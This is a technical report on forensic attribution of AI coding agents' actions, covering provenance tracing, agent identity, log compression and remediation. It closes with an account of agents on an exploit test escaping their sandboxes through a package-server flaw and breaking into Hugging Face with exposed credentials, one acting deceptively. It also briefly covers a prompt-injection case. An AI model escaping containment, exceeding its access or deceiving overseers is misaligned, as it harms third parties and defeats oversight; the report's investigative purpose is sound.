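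*AgentSight* measures how much monitoring slows an agent and presents three case studies. Monitoring increased the time Claude Code took by 3.4% when studying a repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling a project. In one case study, hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the other two, AgentSight found an agent repeating a failed search and recorded six coding agents interfering with each other's work. These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but the paper doesn't measure how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong response.

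### ExecWeave's rule of one candidate

Wong and Chen take a more cautious approach in ExecWeave. When the transcript shows a command, ExecWeave searches the following three seconds for processes that could be running it. The search ends sooner if the transcript records a result for the call or another command. A process is compatible if it has the same program name or the same arguments. If K is the set of compatible processes, the rule is:

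- if K contains exactly one process, link the command to it;
- otherwise, make no link.

ExecWeave marks each link as inferred and doesn't treat it as proof of cause. It also gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but the score isn't a probability, and ExecWeave doesn't use it to choose between candidates.

Wong and Chen tested the rule with negative controls, artificial records in which they knew the right answer. When several compatible processes were visible, ExecWeave made no link, whereas a version that had to choose the nearest one made false links. They then removed the true process and left one compatible impostor. ExecWeave could link the command to the impostor because it was the only compatible process left. A simpler rule that looked only for a unique program path did just as well, so the tests provide no evidence that ExecWeave's extra checks improve accuracy.

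ExecWeave was also run on one real task, with agents built in the AutoGen framework and a model on the same machine. It connected all three of the agents' process references to the process running the framework. This shows that the parts work together, but one run is not enough to tell how often the links are right.

| | AgentSight | ExecWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Clues | ancestry, timing, matching text | timing, program name, arguments |
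| Search period | 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response | up to 3 seconds after a command appears in the record |
| If several processes fit | no stated rule | no link |
| Added running time | 0.4% to 4.9% | 62.3% to 408.8% |
| Measured rate of wrong links in real runs | none | none |

The running times aren't directly comparable. AgentSight's tests included time spent waiting for a model, which hides some of the overhead, while ExecWeave's tests ran programs that constantly wrote files and started other processes. The 408.8% is the median for a task that normally took less than a tenth of a second, so starting the collector accounted for much of it. The 62.3% is for a task of about four seconds. Both ExecWeave figures are for its portable collector, which checks the list of processes at intervals. ExecWeave also has a Linux collector that traces system calls, but the paper gives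 no controlled measurements of its overhead.

### How a missing process shifts the blame

The portable collector can easily produce the situation in the negative control. In this invented case, it checks for processes every 500 milliseconds while two sub-agents, A and B, are working:

| Time | Event | Does the collector record the process? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.00 | A asks to run *python lint.py*, which only checks code for mistakes | no process yet |
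| 10:00:00.10 | Process 501 runs A's command and ends 16 milliseconds later | no |
| 10:00:01.00 | A test that B started a minute earlier runs *python clean.py* as process 502 | yes |
| 10:00:01.80 | Process 502 deletes a folder of results and writes its own number in a log | already recorded |

The transcript doesn't show when A's command finished, so ExecWeave searches the full three seconds. It finds one Python process, number 502, and links it to A's request. The log written by *clean.py* shows that process 502 deleted the folder. Anyone who combines that link with the log will blame A, even though A changed nothing.

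If the collector had recorded process 501 as well, ExecWeave would have found two candidates and made no link. Checking ancestry would also have prevented the mistake, because process 502 descends from B's test.

A short calculation shows how much this depends on the recorder. Let m be the chance that the recorder misses the true process, and q the chance that it records one other compatible process during the search. Assume that these are independent and that there is never more than one other. ExecWeave makes a correct link with probability (1 − m)(1 − q) and a wrong one with probability mq. The share of its links that are wrong is therefore

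mq / [(1 − m)(1 − q) + mq].

The first three miss rates below come from Wong and Chen's tests, with 30 trials each. The last miss rate and q = 10% are assumptions.

| Process and recorder | Miss rate m | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts 16 milliseconds, checked every 20 | 40% | 7% |
| Lasts 263 milliseconds, checked every 500 | 57% | 13% |
| Lasts 16 milliseconds, checked every 500 | 100% | 100% |
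| Any length, recorded by the kernel as it starts | 1% | 0.1% |

Improving the recorder helps attribution more than improving the method for choosing among the processes it recorded. An investigator should test the recorder with planted actions before trusting a unique match.

### Finding the author of a delayed action

Neither tool's matching rules suit a job that runs hours later, because AgentSight follows only the agent program's descendants and ExecWeave searches for three seconds at most.

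*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching labels to files. Each label identifies a particular exchange with the model, whereas Agent-Warden's marks, described earlier, record only that an object is connected to the agent. When the agent program sends the model a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives a new label to the thread (one line of execution inside a process) that sent it. The label then spreads to child processes and through files, much as Agent-Warden's marks do. If *cron* runs a script the agent wrote the previous day, the label leads back to the exchange in which the agent wrote it.

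A new prompt gets a new label even if the agent has just read a file that has an old label. AgentLoupe saves a reference from the new label to the old one instead of merging them, so an investigator can see which prompt came just before an action and which earlier session may have influenced it.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on a scheduled job and on an instruction that one session left in a file for another. It traced both back to their source. They argue that AgentSight would fail in these cases, which follows from its design, but they didn't run the two tools side by side on them. They did compare running times:

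| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | +4.5% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | +2.5% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | +1.7% | +7.7% |

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false label or misses a true one. The scheduler could cause false labels. If *cron* receives a label by reading the agent's entry and passes it to every job it starts, the developer's own jobs will appear to come from the agent. A restart would also erase AgentLoupe's labels, as it does Agent-Warden's marks.

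For the build service, an investigator can use the logged commit fingerprint to trace the compiled program back to the commit. The investigator still has to find out who made the commit, and the author's name in Git isn't enough to establish that.

### Giving each agent its own identity

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to solve. If the agent has its own Linux account, every process it starts has a different user ID from the developer's. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. If each of the three agents that use the package cache had its own password, the cache's log would show which one had replaced a library.

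A separate account doesn't cover actions that another program carries out for the agent. Docker and the build service would still act under their own accounts, as in the confused deputy problem, so their logs need to record who made each request. Separate accounts also don't distinguish sub-agents that share a process.

An agent's own credential identifies it only while nobody else has a copy. NIST points out that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy works. Requiring the agent to sign each request with a private key prevents someone who copied only the token from using it. An intruder who can also use the private key could still act as the agent.

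With its own token, the agent would be recognisable to the cloud provider, but the log might not show which developer it was working for. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a token that names both. The proposal extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. If the coding agent handed a task to a sub-agent with its own identity, the main fields might look like this:

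```
"sub": "developer"
"act": {
  "sub": "sub-agent-3",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The outer *sub* field identifies the person whose authority the sub-agent is using. The outer *act* field identifies whoever is making the request now, and the *act* field nested inside it identifies the agent that passed on the task. OAuth tokens often identify only the registered client program, which isn't enough to tell agents apart when several use the same registration.

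When a request passes from one organisation to another, the receiving side issues a new token under its own control. In McGuinness's example, a person's travel agent contacts a booking company, whose booking tool then contacts an internal service. The traveller remains the subject of each token. The chain of actors stays intact only if each issuer copies it correctly, so the last service must trust the earlier issuers. If the booking tool used its own ordinary credential instead, the internal service's log would show only the tool.

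This is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard, and it had an expiry date of 1 November 2026. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a separate draft that has also expired, would have named the agent when asking the user for consent. That would help show that a person had authorised a particular agent, but general consent wouldn't prove that they had asked for a particular action.

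Official guidance is also unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plans for a project on the subject and ask how organisations can link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of these and is still collecting comments. The project will start with agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

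### Where a request identifier stops

An account or token shows which agent acted, but not which of its thousands of tool calls led to the action. To make that traceable, the agent program can create an identifier for each call and send it with the resulting request. Each program that receives the identifier records it in its own log and includes it in any further requests. OpenTelemetry, a set of open standards for monitoring software, provides a way to do this.

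A command doesn't receive a web request, so the identifier has to reach it another way. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes putting it in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a process normally passes to its children. The agent program has to supply the variable when it starts the command. Every process the command starts can then inherit the identifier, including those that last only a few milliseconds. A log of process starts that includes this variable would link each process to its tool call without guesswork.

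In the example, the identifier would stop in several places:

| Route | Why the identifier stops | What could continue it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | *cron* starts the job later, without the agent's environment | writing the identifier into the job's command |
| A container started through Docker | Docker's service starts the process, not the agent's shell | passing the variable to the container explicitly |
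| A build | the build service receives a commit, not an environment variable | adding the identifier to the commit message |
| A storage bucket | the provider may not log an identifier it doesn't recognise | saving the provider's own request number in the transcript |

Programs can also break the chain by accident. According to Google Cloud's *Trace context*, if no suitable library is available, an application must itself pass the identifier to the operations it starts. A shell script that calls an older program may therefore lose the identifier partway through.

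A dishonest agent could copy another agent's identifier and make its own commands appear to come from that agent. Any process can change the variable that holds the identifier before it starts a child process, and on many systems other processes with the right permissions can read it. The kernel's record of ancestry is harder to fake, so an investigator should check that the identifier agrees with it.

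Even a correct identifier doesn't establish cause. As Wong and Chen explain in ExecWeave, two records that share a request number concern the same request, but this doesn't prove that one event caused the other.

### Responsibility, contribution and "unknown"

Suppose the developer asks the agent to free some storage. The agent writes a script that deletes old files from a bucket, and the developer approves the commit without reading it. The build service runs the script, which also deletes this year's invoices. The process that deleted them belonged to the build service, but it ran code that the agent wrote and the developer approved.

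All three contributed to the result. If the agent had written a correct script or the developer had rejected the commit, the invoices would still be there. Responsibility, however, depends on what each party was supposed to do and could have known. Logs can help, for instance by showing whether the developer opened the script, but they aren't enough to decide who is responsible. The developer's employer might hold the developer responsible for the approval even though the agent made the mistake.

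Asking whether a change would have happened without a particular agent can miss someone who contributed. If two agents independently schedule the deletion of the same folder, it would still be deleted if either one were absent, so this test would rule out both. It is better to record what each agent did and which job ran first.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest four categories for how an action relates to a person's instructions: the user directly requested it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it on its own, or nobody can tell. The invoice deletion belongs in the second category. A scheduled run with no recent message from the user might look like the third, but the user may have requested the schedule weeks earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes changes to incident reports, recommends recording who originally initiated an action and whether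 the agent used a person's permissions or its own.

Investigators can also blame the wrong part of the agent. In the Windows sessions that Yang, Li and colleagues studied, judgements based only on the transcripts attributed 95.1% of failures to the language model. But more than half came from changes to the command on its way to the program. The agent as a whole still caused these failures, but replacing the model wouldn't have fixed them.

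An investigator should name an author only when the evidence rules out every other reasonable candidate. If two candidates remain, or an untested log might have missed another, the correct entry is "unknown", along with the candidates and whatever is certain. The five cases from the start of this section could lead to these entries:

| Change (invented) | Evidence | Entry for the author |
|---|---|---|
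| Settings file | one editor process saved both parties' edits, and the transcript has gaps | unknown: developer or agent |
| Source file | the transcript contains the edit but doesn't name the sub-agent | this agent, sub-agent unknown |
| Library in the shared cache | three agents had the password, and reliable records show that one was off | unknown: either of the other two, or someone with a copied password |
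| Folder deleted by a scheduled job | reliable records link the job's script to tool call 812 | this agent wrote the script, and *cron* ran it |
| File overwritten in a storage bucket | the provider's log contains only the token | unknown: anyone who had the token |

Without an "unknown" entry, the developer would probably get the blame for the settings file, because the account is in the developer's name. Wong and Chen think a false attribution may do more damage than an admitted gap, since readers may assume that a named agent or process is responsible.

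The developer can replace the token and restore the overwritten file while the entry still lists the author of the change as unknown. Stopping an agent or disciplining a person requires stronger evidence. If the provider later supplies network addresses for the requests, the investigator can compare them with the candidates' addresses and revise the entry.

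## Combining the evidence for runs that last days

An investigator usually has to combine several methods for a 48-hour run, because some need far more resources or become less precise as a run gets longer or more agents work at once. The table compares a 48-hour run with a one-hour run at the same level of activity, then shows the effect of using hundreds of agents.

| Method | Cost at 48 hours | Precision at 48 hours | With hundreds of agents |
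|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | same, plus an update whenever rights change | same while rights stay fixed | one calculation covers agents with equal rights, but shared services join their limits together |
| Event records | about 48 times the storage | same miss rate, so about 48 times as many missed events | storage grows with each agent, and shared accounts hide who acted |
| File comparison | same for two scans, but snapshots grow with the changed data | lower, because a file has more time to change and change back | good with separate overlays, poor in a shared folder |
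| Process and file tracing | grows with the number of events | lower, because marks build up | much lower where agents share caches and services |
| Context and memory tracking | labels grow with the number of turns, and checks on pairs grow up to 2,304-fold | lower, because marked text soon reaches every context | much lower with a shared memory |

Tools such as NeuroTaint compare outside texts with tool calls, so a run with 48 times as many of both has 48 × 48 = 2,304 times as many pairs to compare. Adding agents has a similar effect. If 200 agents share a package cache, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 ways for one agent to influence another.

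Marking processes and files while the agent works still takes little processor time. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it added 0.6% to 3.7% to the time spent in the kernel. But the marks rule out fewer objects every hour, because long-lived programs cause dependency explosion. In *ProPatrol*, Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues (2018) split such programs into tasks without modifying them, by recognising the system calls a program makes when it switches between, say, browser tabs. They found the source of all five attacks they staged. However, they had to study each program first, and covered only a browser, an email program and a chat program.

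Over a two-day run, access limits and a well-tested event record are the best ways to rule objects out, and fingerprints are the best way to find lasting changes. Tracing and context tracking are more useful for deciding what to examine first.

All of this depends on the log still existing. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) notes that organisations often delete logs after a few days. In the company where Li and colleagues tested SherAgent, 11.4% of cases had missing log data, partly because logs had expired and partly because filters had dropped or merged file events. Most of the attacks they examined ended within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day and some up to a month. If an investigation starts a week after a 48-hour run, the log of the first hours may already be gone. The developer should therefore keep the log for as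 long as anyone needs to trace the run's later effects.

### How large the log gets

Suppose a machine produces 5,000 events a minute and each record takes 200 bytes. Over 48 hours, that makes

5,000 × 60 × 48 = 14.4 million events, or 2.88 GB.

At 500,000 events a minute, it makes 1.44 billion events, or 288 GB.

Milajerdi and colleagues give this range as typical of audit logs, citing a 2017 paper on detecting attacks. Two other sets of recordings make it possible to check. Hossain, Wang and colleagues, in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, used logs from a desktop computer and several small servers. Ying, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DEHYDRATOR*, used seven recordings, six of them from security exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Dividing their totals by the recording times gives these rates:

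| Recording | Events per minute | Bytes per event | Size over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux desktop, two weeks (Hossain and colleagues) | 3,600 | 178 | 1.8 GB |
| File server, one week (Hossain and colleagues) | 1,430 | 465 | 1.9 GB |
| Web server, one week (Hossain and colleagues) | 280 | 464 | 0.4 GB |
| Seven recordings, 47 hours in total (Ying and colleagues) | at least 355,000 | at most 273 | 279 GB |

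Both ends of the range are therefore realistic, although a quiet server's rate can be well below it. The rates depend heavily on what counts as an event. Hossain and colleagues did not count file opens and closes, so their true rates were higher. In the recordings that Ying and colleagues used, at most one log entry in eight became an arrow in the provenance graph.

None of these machines was running a coding agent. The nearest measurements are from two case studies of AgentLoupe by Bao and colleagues. Each study had five exchanges with the model, and they produced 165 and 126 log entries. At one exchange every ten seconds, an agent would produce only 150 to 200 entries a minute. But these were small demonstrations with no large builds, and AgentLoupe records only certain kinds of event, so they don't establish a typical rate.

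A coding agent probably alternates between the two extremes. Suppose it spends 40 hours producing 200 events a minute and eight hours running builds that produce 500,000 a minute. The 40 quiet hours add 480,000 events and the eight busy hours add 240 million, which together take up about 48 GB. The size of the log depends almost entirely on how long the agent spends running builds.

The record format also affects how much storage the log needs. A log of 1.44 billion events would take about 24 GB in eAudit's 17-byte records and about 1.2 TB in Linux audit's 850-byte records.

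Another way to save space is to record fewer processes. *AgentSight* filters events in the kernel and keeps only those from the agent's processes. The events it keeps are enough to list what the agent touched directly, but an investigator would also need the discarded events to follow the agent's influence through the scheduler, the build service or another agent.

### Shrinking the log while keeping dependencies

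One agent's 288 GB fits on an ordinary disk, but 200 such agents would produce 57.6 TB every two days. Searching is also slow. Michael and colleagues cite a report that even a simple backward search could take days.

Researchers have therefore looked for events they can remove without changing the result of a search. The simplest method, causality-preserving reduction, removes a repeated write if the process has received nothing new since the previous one. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, describes this method as safe for most later analysis but limited in how much it saves. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it reduced the number of events by a factor of 1.8 on average. It can't remove repeated events when a process alternates between reading one file and writing another, which programs often do.

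Hossain and colleagues merge events in this case too. Their program goes through the log in time order and treats each process or file as a series of versions. A process or file gets a new version when it gains a new dependency after passing information on. If the current version of a process already has an arrow to a file, the program drops further writes from that version to that file. If a script reads file A and writes file B 1,000 times, the program keeps two events instead of 2,000, as long as nothing else changes A in the meantime.

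They call this full dependence preservation and define it by two conditions:

- A backward search from any object at any time finds the same objects as it would in the complete log.
- A forward search from any object also finds the same objects, provided that it starts at the beginning of the log or when the object has just gained a new dependency.

The second condition leaves out other starting times because an object can't become compromised while nothing new is reaching it.

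This method reduced the number of events 7-fold on average. Together with a compact file format, it made logs 35 times smaller, which would reduce 288 GB to about 8 GB. The program handles nearly a million events per second, so it could process 1.44 billion in about 25 minutes. A coding agent's log might shrink less, because a coding agent starts many short processes and the method never drops the start of a process. The best result, a 15-fold reduction, came from a desktop where long-running programs such as browsers dominated.

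The paper proves that the main steps preserve these dependencies. The proof doesn't cover a shortcut that drops events between two objects that already send data both ways. This shortcut could affect an agent program and a shell it keeps open.

Even where the proof applies, the reduced log can't answer every question. Suppose a script started by the agent writes *config.ini* at 10:00, the developer edits the file at 10:02, and the script writes it again at 10:05 without having read anything new. The method can drop the last write, because the file already depends on the script. The reduced log would still show that both had changed the file, but the developer's edit would wrongly appear to be the last change.

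A looser version, source dependence preservation, cut the number of events by a factor of 9.2. It keeps only dependencies on sources, which are objects with no earlier cause in the log, such as network connections and files that existed before recording began. If two sub-agents' scripts depend on the same sources and both write to one report, this version can drop the second script's write. It is therefore suitable for finding how an intruder got in, but not for determining which sub-agent changed a file.

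Michael and colleagues tested several reduction methods on six staged attacks and found that they could shrink a log by up to 93.7% while keeping as little as 7.3% of the attack-related evidence. The evidence measure counts events, so it overstates the loss when the goal is to list dependencies. A method that keeps one of 100 identical reads loses 99% of those events but still shows that the read happened. The loss is more serious for an investigator who needs times or the number of attempts.

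Garbage collection, another method Michael and colleagues tested, removes events about files and processes that no longer exist and affected nothing that remains. It would erase the history of *dump.txt*, the file that the agent created and deleted in the earlier example. They warn that it could also remove evidence that data left the machine, because network connections don't last.

The paper's own method, LogApprox, learns which files a program normally uses and removes events involving those files. It kept all the events that identified the attacks, but it would be a poor choice for building O because an agent's ordinary reads also count as touches.

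### Compressing the graph with Dehydrator

Ying and colleagues' Dehydrator keeps every event in the graph and stores it in less space. It does this in three steps:

1. It replaces repeated names with short numbers, and each time with its distance from the earliest one.
2. It groups all the arrows that lead into an object into one record.
3. It trains a small neural network to reproduce each record from the object's number, and saves a table that corrects the network's mistakes.

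On average, Dehydrator reduced a graph from 1,599 MB to 247 MB, a saving of 84.55%. The saving comes from the first two steps rather than the network. In five of the recordings, those steps reduced the table of events to 4.7% of its original size, and adding the network with its corrections brought the total back up to 12%. The network lets an investigator search the data without unpacking all of it.

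Dehydrator is lossless only for the details it puts into the graph, which by default are each event's source, target, time and type of operation. It discards everything else, including user numbers and whether a call succeeded. An investigator who needs to separate failed reads from successful ones has to add each call's outcome before compression or keep the original log.

Dehydrator is also slow. It took 53 minutes on average to store a recording, compared with 21 seconds for the graph database Neo4j. Those 53 minutes were about 13% of the time the recording covered, so one server running Dehydrator could keep up with about seven machines. Following arrows back four steps from the busiest quarter of the objects tested took 395 seconds, compared with 67 for Neo4j. Dehydrator groups arrows by their target, which suits backward searches. To search forward from the agent, an investigator would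 probably need a second copy grouped by source.

Grouping saves space only if the graph has at least about three arrows per object. The recordings averaged about 22, but a log of many short processes that each touch one or two files could fall below three.

The safest arrangement is to keep the complete log on another machine, compressed with an ordinary tool such as *gzip*, and to search a reduced copy. If the answer to a question isn't in the reduced copy, the investigator can go back to the complete log.

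### Applying the bound to one run

Suppose the outer limit A for the example run contains 40,000 objects. The records list 620 of them as touched, so these are in O. Another 1,500 objects in A lack a trusted record, perhaps because the recorder failed during one build. Applying the bound from the start of the report gives

620 ≤ number of objects touched ≤ 620 + 1,500 = 2,120.

The investigator has ruled out the other 37,880 objects, about 95% of the outer limit, because trusted records cover them and contain no touch.

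That conclusion depends on the records being complete. Suppose the planted-action test showed that the recorder could be missing up to 1% of touches. If the agent touched each object only once, it could have touched up to about 620 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 6 of the other 37,880 objects in addition to the 620 recorded. The investigator should therefore look for a second source of evidence, such as the cloud provider's log, before ruling out a very valuable object.

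Next, the investigator compares fingerprints from before and after the run. For 1,320 of the 1,500 uncertain objects, the fingerprints match, so their contents have no lasting change. The other 180 either differ or have no earlier fingerprint. Together with the 620 recorded objects, this leaves

620 + 180 = 800

objects whose contents the agent may have changed for good. Comparing the 620 as well would probably reduce this number, because the agent may only have read many of them.

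The limit for reads remains 2,120, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show whether anyone read a file. A match doesn't rule out a temporary change either. If the agent changed a build setting, built a program and then changed the setting back, the setting would be among the 1,320 cleared objects, but the program would still have been built with the wrong setting.

Anything that the agent only influenced still needs a separate list, because it might lie outside A.

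### Inspecting, restoring, rebuilding or replacing

What to do about an uncertain object depends on how likely it is that the agent touched it and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Let p be the chance that the agent touched it in a harmful way, L the expected loss if it did and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. If acting prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

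Suppose replacing a private key costs $100 in staff time and leaving a stolen one valid would cost $50,000 on average. The developer should replace the key if the chance that the agent read it is above 100 / 50,000 = 0.2%. In the earlier example, the chance was still about 1% after a clean log, so the developer should replace the key.

Inspection is often cheaper than rebuilding, but it can miss things. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent put something harmful into a shared library. Inspecting the library costs $500 and finds 90% of harmful changes. Rebuilding it from trusted source code costs $2,000 and removes any such change. If an inspection finds something, the library needs rebuilding anyway. The expected total costs are:

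| Choice (invented figures) | A missed change costs $100,000 | A missed change costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the library alone | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Inspect it | $1,090 | $5,590 |
| Rebuild it | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Inspection is better when a missed change costs less than about $282,000, and rebuilding is better above that. The chance that the agent changed the library is the same in both columns, so the investigator needs to know what each object is for as well as how likely the agent is to have changed it.

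The objects in the worked example might divide like this:

| Objects (invented) | Number | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files that the developer also edited | 540 | inspect | restoring them would erase the developer's work |
| Settings and documents that nobody else changed | 60 | restore | trusted earlier copies exist |
| Libraries in the shared cache | 200 | rebuild | other agents run them, and harmful code is hard to spot |
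| Files with passwords, keys or tokens, from the 2,120 in the read limit | 14 | replace the credentials | the agent may have read them, even if they haven't changed |

Restoring a file requires a good copy from before the agent's first change, and such copies are often missing. Zhong and colleagues examined public reports of file misuse. Among the reports where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 29% described recovery that took real effort, such as finding a backup, 17% partial loss and 23% permanent loss.

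If the agent could have gained administrator access, the developer should normally rebuild the whole virtual machine from a trusted installation image, because an altered kernel could give false information to any inspection program running on that machine. The developer then has to inspect anything copied to the new machine, because the old home directory, for example, could contain a harmful script.

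The investigator should first stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, then copy the disk, the logs and any snapshots before restoring any files, because restoring files destroys evidence. The developer should create the new credentials on another machine. If the new key goes onto the old machine while one of the agent's processes is still running there, the key immediately falls within the read limit.

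### Dividing a long run into short periods

The developer could make a later investigation easier by dividing the 48 hours into 12 periods of four hours. At the end of each period, a program outside the agent's control would:

1. stop every process the agent started,
2. cancel the agent's credentials,
3. save the logs and a snapshot on another machine,
4. start a new virtual machine from a clean image and copy over only the committed code and a short note about the task,
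5. issue new credentials that cover only the next task.

Stopping the processes is essential because a process that already has a file open can keep using it after losing permission to reopen it.

Each period i then has its own outer limit Aᵢ, recorded touches Oᵢ and objects without a trusted record Uᵢ. The bound for the whole run combines them:

T ⊆ (O₁ ∪ (A₁ ∩ U₁)) ∪ ... ∪ (O₁₂ ∪ (A₁₂ ∩ U₁₂)).

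Suppose the recorder fails completely during hour 30. In an undivided run, the agent could have touched any of the 40,000 objects during that hour, so the upper limit rises to 40,000. In a divided run, if the credentials for the eighth period, which includes hour 30, open only 4,000 objects, the failure adds at most 4,000. Dividing the run helps only if each period's credentials have narrower rights than an undivided run's would. New tokens with the same rights as the old ones would limit how long a stolen token works, but they wouldn't reduce the number of objects the agent could have touched.

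A fresh start may also help the agent follow its instructions. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent's instructions were no longer in its context, for example because the agent program had shortened a long conversation. Each new period starts with the developer's full rules in the context.

Shorter periods leave less working time. Dividing the run into 12 periods requires 11 changeovers. If each takes ten minutes, they take 110 minutes in total, or about 4% of the run. One-hour periods would require 47 changeovers and take up 16%.

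Many effects can still cross from one period to the next:

| What crosses (invented example) | Do new credentials stop it? | Does a clean virtual machine stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the old token on another computer | yes, if someone cancels the old token | no |
| A scheduled job on the virtual machine | no | yes |
| An instruction in a repository file | no | no, because the repository moves too |
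| A changed library in the shared cache | no | no |
| A misleading note about the task | no | no |
| Data already sent elsewhere | no | no |

Bao and colleagues used AgentLoupe to trace two cases, the scheduled job and the instruction in a file. A new virtual machine would erase AgentLoupe's labels, so the changeover program should save a fingerprint of each item it copies and the number of the period in which the item was produced.

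Even a short chain of events can cross a changeover. A one-hour chain that starts at a random time in a four-hour period has a 25% chance of continuing past the end of that period.

Suppose someone discovers that a web page misled the agent in period 3. Each period after that started from the code the previous one had left, so the page could have influenced all nine later periods. If the tasks are independent, the developer can avoid this by starting every period from the original repository and merging the results after a review. Code from period 3 then can't reach period 4 through the repository, although it still could through the package cache.

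## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the procedure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies, a team of outside researchers and a group working only from public traces then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done. This was harder than in the case of the developer's virtual machine because about 700 agents took part, they used machines belonging to several organisations, and Hugging Face's record of their activity covers nearly 108 hours.

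The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The sandboxes could get software from a shared package server, much like the package cache in the example. OpenAI's August technical report says that agents used a previously unknown weakness in this server to reach the internet, starting on 8 July. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

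Agents guessed that Hugging Face might have material that would help them pass. They found users' login credentials exposed online and got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### Four investigations with different evidence

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the later account's summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Investigators matched these actions to the company's own platform logs, and Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

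The matching mattered because the agents had administrator rights on the outside machine and could have changed its logs. The summary doesn't give the number of matched actions.

OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, logs from its own systems and files from an outside storage account the agents had used. It reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator rights on at least one production machine.

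OpenAI invited researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged through the package server. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show how many agents took part, so OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the main message board.

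The researchers then checked this collection for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they believed they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. The check resembles the planted-action test described earlier, with the agents' own messages as the markers. It doesn't cover actions that left no message on the board.

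The researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, because there was far too much text to read by hand. The model made mistakes, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, because commercial models refused to process the attack data. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

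The fourth investigation, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, came out on 25 September. Its researchers collected links that the agents had left on a public link-shortening site and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from them.

| Investigators | Main evidence | Amount | What they couldn't learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | logs from the outside machine, matched to platform logs | about 17,600 actions | whose agents they were |
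| OpenAI | transcripts, its own logs, files from a storage account | no total given | what Hugging Face's internal logs contained |
| METR and Redwood Research | transcripts and messages | about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | the full extent of the intrusion, which was outside their remit |
| Swarm traces | public links | over 80,000 pieces of code and data | anything the agents did without leaving a public link |

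The different evidence led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The commands alone fit either explanation.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines also differ. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first command with administrator rights on an outside machine that Hugging Face recovered ran at 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code on what appears to be the same machine at 08:30, and administrator rights were confirmed at 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, which may explain the earlier time. There may also have been commands before 04:01 that investigators did not recover.

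### How the known scope changed

| Date in 2026 | Account | What the agents had reached |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | "a limited set of internal datasets", several credentials and several internal clusters, with customer data still under review |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | five customer datasets, and operational records about search queries |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report | 41 workers, four private repositories, production database credentials and dozens of keys for outside services |
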